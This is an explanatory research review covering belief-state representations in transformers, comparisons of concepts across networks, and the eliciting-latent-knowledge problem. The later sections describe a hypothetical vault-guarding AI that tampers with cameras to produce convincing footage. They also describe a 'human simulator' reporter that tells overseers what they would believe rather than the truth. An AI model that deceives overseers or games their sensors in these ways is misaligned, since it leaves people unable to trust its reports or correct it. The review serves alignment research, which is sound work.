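Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for belief states in *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. For each symbol it reads, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds. The researchers trained one transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Mess3's belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers then fitted a *linear probe*, which estimates the probability of each hidden state as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, plus a constant. The probe's estimates closely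 reproduced the fractal.

A probe with 64 inputs might find a pattern by chance, so the group ran several controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would give the same result. The group therefore used a second process, which repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. At the start of a cycle, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after the first random bit, but now the observer has to remember that bit to predict the third. In the trained network, the distances between the recovered belief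 states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95. R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31.

The researchers recovered these belief states only by combining all the layers, since no single layer held them. The last layer only has to produce the next symbol's probabilities, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Someone who inspects one layer may therefore miss part of the network's summary.

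Sufficiency doesn't explain why a *linear* probe works. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. Training seems to favour an arrangement that is easy to read.

### Few dimensions, many beliefs

Exact prediction often requires infinitely many causal states, but these may differ in only a few dimensions. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a four-symbol process that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes the process exactly, and two numbers specify any belief state. A linear probe recovered the two-dimensional pattern of belief states from the activations of the networks, which were ordinary software with no quantum components.

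The group compared the angles between belief states in the theory with those in the networks. Across three processes and two architectures, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. It was between 0.36 and 0.88 when the group instead used the belief states of an observer who uses only the last three symbols. Networks with random weights fitted poorly. Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, all learned essentially the same geometry.

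The networks still reach this geometry in different ways. A recurrent network can update its belief after each symbol, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that the attention step, which brings in information from earlier symbols, adds a separate correction for each. In one of their Mess3 networks, a symbol's weight fell by 45% with each step back in the sequence. The sums form a different fractal from the ideal observer's, and the next part of the network converts it into approximately the ideal observer's fractal.

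Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied how a network represents several hidden processes at once. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into one symbol out of 432, so nothing in the data labelled the parts. Each process has a three-dimensional latent space, and a belief about it varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, compared with the 135 that the joint form would have needed. The network also represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular directions.

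The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, and a genuine symbol gives information about all five processes together, so beliefs about the five become correlated. Keeping five separate beliefs therefore loses information. The networks still moved to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They used more only later, when the noise was heavy enough that the lost information significantly worsened their predictions. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the separate form, which keeps less information than the minimal sufficient statistic but is a much shorter summary.

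Separate beliefs also appear when the processes influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two processes responded to each other's output, and a linear probe recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992.

### Language models that meet a new process

These networks were small and trained on nothing else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models already trained on ordinary data. The prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, from one of 40 hidden Markov processes. The researchers designed 30 of the processes, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. In each model's best layer, a linear probe recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

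The group also changed the activations to match a different belief state. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting an unrelated belief did not.

However, the fits look better than they should. For most of the process types, a probe also recovered "belief states" surprisingly well from sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one or on nothing at all. The group had also chosen processes that the models predict well. A changed belief might affect the output only through the next letter's probabilities. The models' predictions were close to optimal, but a rule that uses only recent letters could have done as well. For each type of process, a typical prediction from Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, was about as good as one based on the last three to five letters. The activations often held more predictive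 information than the models used in their output.

The result weakens further when the data look like real text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in text and trained a network on it. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. A probe identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. The network may keep less than the minimal sufficient statistic, or it may store the rest in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

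### More than the minimum

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the belief state, so they are sufficient, but they may contain much more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a standard transformer maps different prompts to different final activations, with probability 1 over its random starting weights.

The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that, unless it is zero for all weights, it is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different final activations, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore avoid the set where the distance is zero, and the group shows that training never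 moves them into it.

Computers round numbers, which could make the activations for two different prompts identical, so the group also searched for such collisions. They compared the final activations of 100,000 prompts in each of six language models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two the same. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2, a small model.

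By the exact definition, then, a transformer's final state is as large as the complete record. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output probabilities. If no two prompts give exactly the same predictions, each prompt is its own causal state under those predictions. Exact minimality is therefore not a useful standard for such a model, and a test has to measure how much of the stored detail makes a noticeable difference.

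Networks also keep distinctions that have no effect on their outputs. The recurrent network in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Two states are enough for this, but the network had far more. It gave short sequences in particular separate states even when any continuation would produce the same outputs. Merging the equivalent states left two.

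Measuring how well a summary predicts cannot reveal such excess information. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) gives a controlled example in which an eight-state summary predicts as well as the minimal four-state summary but stores about 30% more information about the past.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers on variants of the board game Othello. In the normal game, a move can flip the colour of an opponent's pieces. In a variant without flipping, a piece's square determines its colour, so a predictor never has to represent colour separately. A linear probe read the complete board perfectly from the network trained on this variant, but also from an untrained network. When the researchers edited the trained network's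 activations to change a piece's colour, the predicted moves didn't change to match. The same kind of edit worked well in the normal game.

The group then tested whether a broader target would produce a fuller summary. In another of their artificial worlds, two discs move across a plane, and the network predicts a one-dimensional view of them. Probes could read the discs' positions, but using the probes to edit those positions mostly failed to change the predictions to match. On a scale from −1 (the prediction ignores the edit) to +1 (it follows the edit completely), the two editing methods scored 0.21 and −0.07 in a version with a coarse view. When the researchers trained the network to predict views from viewpoints that changed unpredictably, the scores rose to 0.55 and 0.42. This fits the theory of causal states, because the network's summary now had to cover more possible futures.

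### Do networks trained on different things agree?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The main evidence comes from comparing image networks with text networks.

The comparison uses the networks' embeddings. Take n pictures with captions. For each pair i, find the k pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of picture i, and the k captions closest to caption i. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists:

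score = (1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, for which unrelated embeddings would score about 0.01. They found that the embeddings of better language models agreed more with those of vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with up to a million pairs. With k still small, the tendency of better language models to match vision models more closely was much weaker.

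Part of this change comes from the measure, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog might be other dogs. In a very large one, they might be dogs of the same breed on the same kind of lawn, and the captions may not mention the lawn. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes this point formally and concludes that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. The small test is therefore still evidence that the networks agree about broad categories, even though the large test counts against agreement about fine detail.

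*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures how closely the models in 204 pairs agree on how similar two items are, correcting the scores for chance. When only rough agreement was required, larger vision models generally matched language models better. As the required agreement became stricter, the scores fell towards zero.

Large networks are also more likely to look similar by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares the similarity scores with those for randomly paired inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours. These results support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks often put the same things near each other. They give much less support to the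 claim that networks are converging on a single detailed geometry.

### Translation without a dictionary

A translation between two agents may exist without anyone being able to find it. The strongest evidence that people can sometimes find one comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which introduced vec2vec, a method for translating between the embeddings of two text encoders (networks that represent passages of text). The method receives embeddings from both encoders, but never two embeddings of the same passage, so it has to match the overall shapes of the two collections.

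The researchers tested it on 65,536 texts in groups of 8,192. After translating an embedding, they ranked all the texts in the group by how close their true embeddings were to the translation. The table shows the results for one pair of encoders. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Method | Cosine similarity to the true embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
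|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport, a standard matching method | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

In the middle row, optimal transport produced embeddings that pointed in roughly the right direction but almost never identified the text. Similarity scores can mislead in this way because a similarity of 0.70 can come from features that all the embeddings share.

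The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task, which suggests that the translation can be simple. But both encoders represent whole passages of text, and vec2vec learned from the same dataset that supplied the test passages. The result doesn't show that one could translate an AI's internal concept of a diamond this way.

### Features that depend on the random seed

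Even if two networks hold the same information, comparing their concepts requires dividing that information into separate parts. A common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. Researchers often hope that each feature corresponds to one concept.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders that were trained on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B and differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between different starts. Partial overlap appeared in three language models, and its amount depended on the type of autoencoder.

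Because the language model was identical each time, the result shows that the same information can be divided in many ways, not that networks disagree. In the same way, one could replace the gear's speed and temperature with their sum and difference. Anyone who compares two networks using the features autoencoders find in them may mistake a difference between the autoencoders for a difference between the networks' concepts.

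*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them often covered the same few dimensions in every run, divided differently each time. The disagreement therefore matters less than the 30% figure suggests, though someone looking for a particular feature may not find it in a new run.

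### What a similarity score leaves out

Two networks can have a perfect nearest-neighbour score even if they hold different information. Suppose the second network copies the first's embeddings and adds a number that records whether a photograph was taken at night. If that number is small enough, it never changes which photographs are closest, so the score is 1 even though only the second network is sure to distinguish day from night.

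Two networks can also hold the same information and have a low score. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the final activations of two transformers each determine the prompt, so they are functions of each other, even if one transformer has never been trained. Checking whether one network's state is a function of another's is therefore too weak a test for large language models. The comparison should depend on how easily one state can be computed from the other, as with the encrypted count of heads.

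*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow in the dark". Two networks with the same geometry would respond the same way under either reading, so a similarity score can't show which reading is correct.

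Networks could also agree because they share training data. Many learn from the same web pages, whose photos and captions reflect what people choose to record. The four architectures that learned the same belief geometry also had data from the same process. Similar training methods may also favour similar solutions. The translation theorem predicts more specifically that agreement is reliable for natural latents but not for other variables. A single score for the whole embedding can't test this because it averages over natural latents and other variables.

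### Chess concepts that people lacked

Networks that agree with each other may still differ from people. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked inside it for concepts that chess players did not have.

Researchers studying AlphaZero kept a candidate concept only if it was both informative and new. They checked that it was informative by teaching it to another AI, and that it was new by comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games. They then gave four of the world's top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts. All four did better after studying the positions than before.

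The experiment is evidence that people and AlphaZero can form different concepts while playing the same game by the same rules, and that people can learn some of the concepts they missed. Centuries of human play had not produced all of AlphaZero's concepts, but experts could use the new ones after limited study. The sample was only four players, and practice with unfamiliar positions may account for some of their improvement. All four were already among the best players in the world, so the experiment doesn't show how much a weaker player could have learned from the same positions.

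## Finding human concepts inside an AI's model

The AlphaZero researchers took concepts from a machine and taught them to people. Getting an AI to pursue a human goal requires the opposite, because people state the goal in their own concepts and the AI plans with different ones.

An agent can even lose the concepts that define its own goal, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent knows classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it could then no longer use the goal to decide which states to prefer. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever model it uses. But its builders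 care about the region's actual temperature, and a broken thermometer stuck at the right reading might satisfy the agent's goal just as well.

De Blanc's remedy was to translate the goal. One map gives each state in the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one, and the new state's value is the average value of those old states, weighted by probability. A second map goes from the old model to the new. The method searches for the pair of maps that lets each model best simulate the other. To simulate one model with the other, it translates a state, predicts the result of an action, and translates the result back. In a small test, an agent believed that a corridor had four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It then learned that there were five positions. Its sensors showed only whether it was at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The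 best maps matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior ones, so the agent still went to the right-hand end.

That goal was easy to translate because the sensors revealed whether the agent had reached it. If the agent had wanted the second position from the left, the same maps would have assigned values of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new third position, which is harder to justify. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

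In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth applied the same worry to people and an AI meant to help them. Most of what people value is a latent variable in their model of the world. They want their friends to be happy, but they can't be sure from a smile, which may be forced. They also care about strangers they'll never meet, and a few care about the happiness of ghosts. The AI can't just adopt the human model, because parts of it predict badly, but the variables may have no definition outside that model. Wentworth asked which functions of which variables, in the world or in the AI's model, correspond to the latent variables in a human's model.

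An AI that misidentifies human concepts can draw terrible conclusions from honest feedback. Suppose it shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world near the bottom if they notice news photographs of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people prefer unreported mass killings to reported ones.

### The diamond in the vault

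A year later, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, gave the problem its best-known form. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the cameras will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. It seems the AI must work out what happens to the diamond to predict such footage. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training the AI to report such facts.

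The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. A *direct translator* finds the facts in the AI's model and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

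Christiano and colleagues looked for a property of the human simulator that training could penalise. One candidate is length, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the direct translator may grow with the AI's own model and eventually become longer than the simulator. A penalty on computing time has much the same problem, though they thought it more promising. They also considered penalising reporters that depend on the AI's finished footage, because the AI works out the facts earlier. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The AI then works out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place.

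### The theorem's conditions, tried on the vault

The translation theorem might help find human concepts inside an AI's model, because under it any redundant human concept is a function of any AI latents that mediate. The concept can be a single fact, such as whether the diamond is there. The table lists the conditions for Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee.

| Condition | Honest cameras | Tampered cameras |
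|---|---|---|
| *Agreed observables*: people and the AI divide the data into the same two parts, here the footage from two cameras | Met | Met |
| *Agreed predictions*: they give the same joint probabilities to the two parts | Nearly met | Doubtful, since only the AI can follow the plan |
| *Mediation*: the two parts are independent given the AI's latents | Met if the AI's model explains why the cameras agree | Met even if the AI represents nothing but the footage |
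| *Redundancy*: each part alone determines the human concept | Nearly met | Not met |

Suppose first that the diamond is there half the time, and that each camera independently misreports whether it is there 1% of the time. Each camera then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. If the AI's latents mediate exactly, they leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty, down from 1 bit, which is a useful guarantee.

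Now suppose that the two cameras always agree but a thief can fool both. In 90% of cases the diamond is there and the cameras show it. In 9% it is gone and they show an empty pedestal, and in 1% it is gone and they show the diamond anyway. On average, each camera still leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so the guarantee looks as good as before. But tampering this rare has little effect on almost any average. An AI whose latents recorded only the footage would satisfy mediation exactly, and anyone who relied on those latents would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe every time the thief fooled the cameras.

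Tampering becomes more common when an AI chooses plans based on the footage they produce. If the cameras always show the diamond and half of the plans achieve this by tampering, each camera leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. The bound is then 2 bits, which guarantees nothing about a one-bit fact like this. But "the cameras show a diamond" satisfies both mediation and redundancy exactly, so the theorem guarantees a translation of the human simulator's answer.

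People could also restore agreement by adopting the AI's probabilities for the footage. But redundancy would still fail, because they would then have to adopt its probabilities for tampering too.

A better option is to choose different observables, which can include things nobody has looked at yet. An inspector could open the vault tomorrow, and a jeweller could test the stone next week. Either result would nearly settle whether the diamond is there, so that fact is nearly redundant across the two. But an AI that learned only from camera footage has no reason to predict what the jeweller will find, and without that prediction there is nothing for people to agree with. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all, and the owners would have to keep installing more to protect the diamond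 from their own AI.

### Picking out the right function

Even when all the conditions hold, the function may be infeasible to compute, like the inverse of a one-way function. People also have to pick it out from all the other functions of the same latents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the existence of a map can be weak evidence about what a network computes. They studied *causal abstraction*, a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the value of one variable with its value for a different input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm implies. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can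 pass the test for any algorithm. They also found maps that passed 100% of the tests in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

A powerful enough map performs the very computation that it is supposed to find in the network. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this, but a linear map misses anything that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. But one of their results suggests that a map's simplicity is informative, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on.

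Some researchers try to narrow the choice of function by improving the network instead. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict an environment, and each of its variables may mix several real ones, such as position and speed. *DSReg* (2026) gives a training method that provably separates such mixtures into the individual variables, though it doesn't determine their order or signs. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) considers agents that act as well as watch. When the dynamics are linear and the variables are normally distributed, sufficiently varied actions let the network learn how the world responds to any action in any state, but the network's variables still match the real ones only up to a rotation or reflection.

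A wrong sign is serious for a yes-or-no fact because it turns "there" into "gone". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a translation between "Latin" and "English" concepts is perfectly consistent even though each Latin word means the opposite of its English partner. Comparing the concepts with labelled examples corrects this mistake, but it can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because both match every label that people can give correctly.

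### Differences that predict nothing

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. (A reporter might earn that reward by reacting to some other hidden difference, though.)

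Such pairs also show how eliciting knowledge conflicts with keeping minimal summaries. If two situations give the same probabilities for all future footage, a minimal summary would merge them, and no reporter could determine from it whether the diamond was there. The owner therefore needs the AI to keep more than the minimum. Large networks generally do, but they may not keep this particular distinction in a usable form.

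Christiano and colleagues focus on clear cases of knowledge, in which some feature of the AI's computation tracks a fact and thereby improves its predictions. A theft that the AI must infer to predict the footage is a clear case. A swap from last year is less clearly one if it no longer affects anything the AI has to predict, but the owner cares about both. People also care about the happiness of strangers, which may never affect their own observations.

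People's preferences can also depend on a feature that prediction alone gives no reason to single out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method in which a language model labels examples without human help, by searching for labels that are consistent and predict each other. The researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model could presumably detect which poems mentioned the sun, but nothing in its instructions indicated that this was what "better" meant. A few labelled pairs might well have been enough to show this.

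### An AI that sees more

The theorem covers agents who make the same predictions, but people want a capable AI because it predicts better than they do. Suppose the vault's AI can also read a log of the cameras' electrical current, and learns from it that someone is playing back an old recording. The owners can't interpret the log and remain 99% sure that the diamond is there. They and the AI now make different predictions about what an inspector would find. As the copying channel example showed, even a modest difference in predictions can leave one agent with a natural latent that the other lacks.

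A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised the general problem of AIs that learn from variables people can't learn much from. The reply was that two agents can learn from different sources and disagree about other things, as long as they agree about some part of the world. That seems a fair answer for concepts like dogs and trees. It helps less in the vault, where people consult the AI about the things they can't predict.

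Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people whatever the vault's AI has learned, but they doubt that this would always be practical. For example, training an AI to explain why a protein folds in a certain way may take much more computation than training one to predict how it folds. They also consider searching directly for the model that would let people predict best. In the worst case, that model has no concept of "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could not use it to answer the original question.

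### Ordinary words and worst cases

Wentworth and Lorell have a good argument that the situation is better than this for most words. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and even more possible rules for which of them contain a dog. A learner would need roughly one labelled example per possible image to pick out an arbitrary rule. People need only one to five examples, so they must already have found a small set of candidate meanings by noticing patterns in what they see.

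Two people can learn the word "dog" without seeing any of the same dogs, so the pattern it names has to be recoverable from different samples, which is the redundancy condition. The samples have to be large, because a single dog might be unusual, for example by having three legs. If people also want words to carry as much information as possible, then the meanings of words are natural latents, wherever natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the argument looks circular, since it assumes that somebody has already sorted the dogs from everything else, and they expect a theory of clustering to fill this gap.

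Others are less sure how widely the argument applies. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the literature has too few precisely worked examples and is vague about how the mathematics applies to them. Chan and colleagues mention Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many very similar natural concepts for the theory to be useful. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

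The argument also works much better for the word "diamond" than for the sentence "the diamond is in the vault", because an AI can learn what diamonds are from many examples without learning where this one is. Knowing the word could still help with the sentence. An AI that has learned about diamonds from weights, sales and laboratory tests as well as pictures has more reason to distinguish a diamond from an image of one than an AI that has seen only camera footage.

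Christiano and colleagues would not count any of this as a solution. They reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible way an AI might work that would defeat it, even if most AIs won't work that way. They do this because a method that works up to human level may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also say they can check many methods on paper in the time it takes to test one on a computer. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard exists. Mediation and agreed predictions are assumptions about the AI, so a plausible AI for which either fails is a counterexample by this standard. We would need experiments to find out whether either fails in practice.

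### Teaching the concept instead

Several groups have tried to teach an AI a concept, or to work on the concept directly, without assuming that it will translate. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting language models to tell true statements from false ones. Some of the methods learn from easy questions with known answers, as the reporter in the vault would. Others use no answers; one approach is to look for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

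None of the methods worked reliably under the conditions that the researchers expect in practice. When statements from a fact-checking website differed in accuracy and political leaning, most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The methods also did worse on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. This resembles a human simulator on a small scale, since the methods picked up what a person thinks rather than what is true. Combining the two kinds of method, or using several predictors at once, helped only partly.

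Labels can also describe the person giving the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The training often rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, but each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

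The vault needs this kind of generalisation, from flawed judges to a perfect one. But the model failed to learn it in three of the nine training runs, and the task was only to add single digits. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, the method raised a model's even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model scored 82.0% before it was trained on the slanted articles, so the method undid only part of the drop.

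Another approach is to change something inside the network and observe the effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested this with concepts known in advance. Most features responded to only one concept, but changing a single feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. A feature that responds only to diamonds may therefore be a poor tool for changing what the network represents about diamonds.

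The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach based on looking for cases in which the AI predicts the usual footage for an unusual reason, such as tampering. This approach doesn't depend on finding a "diamond" variable. If an alarm were raised, the owners would not know what had happened, but they could refuse to carry out the plan.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* relies least on the hope that people and AIs already share concepts. It argues that existing human languages are inadequate for discussing what models represent, and proposes creating new words for a model's concepts, which people can then use in questions and instructions. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are some evidence that people can pick up such concepts. But in the vault example, the owners would have to ask the AI what a new word meant, and a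 human simulator would give them whatever explanation they found convincing.
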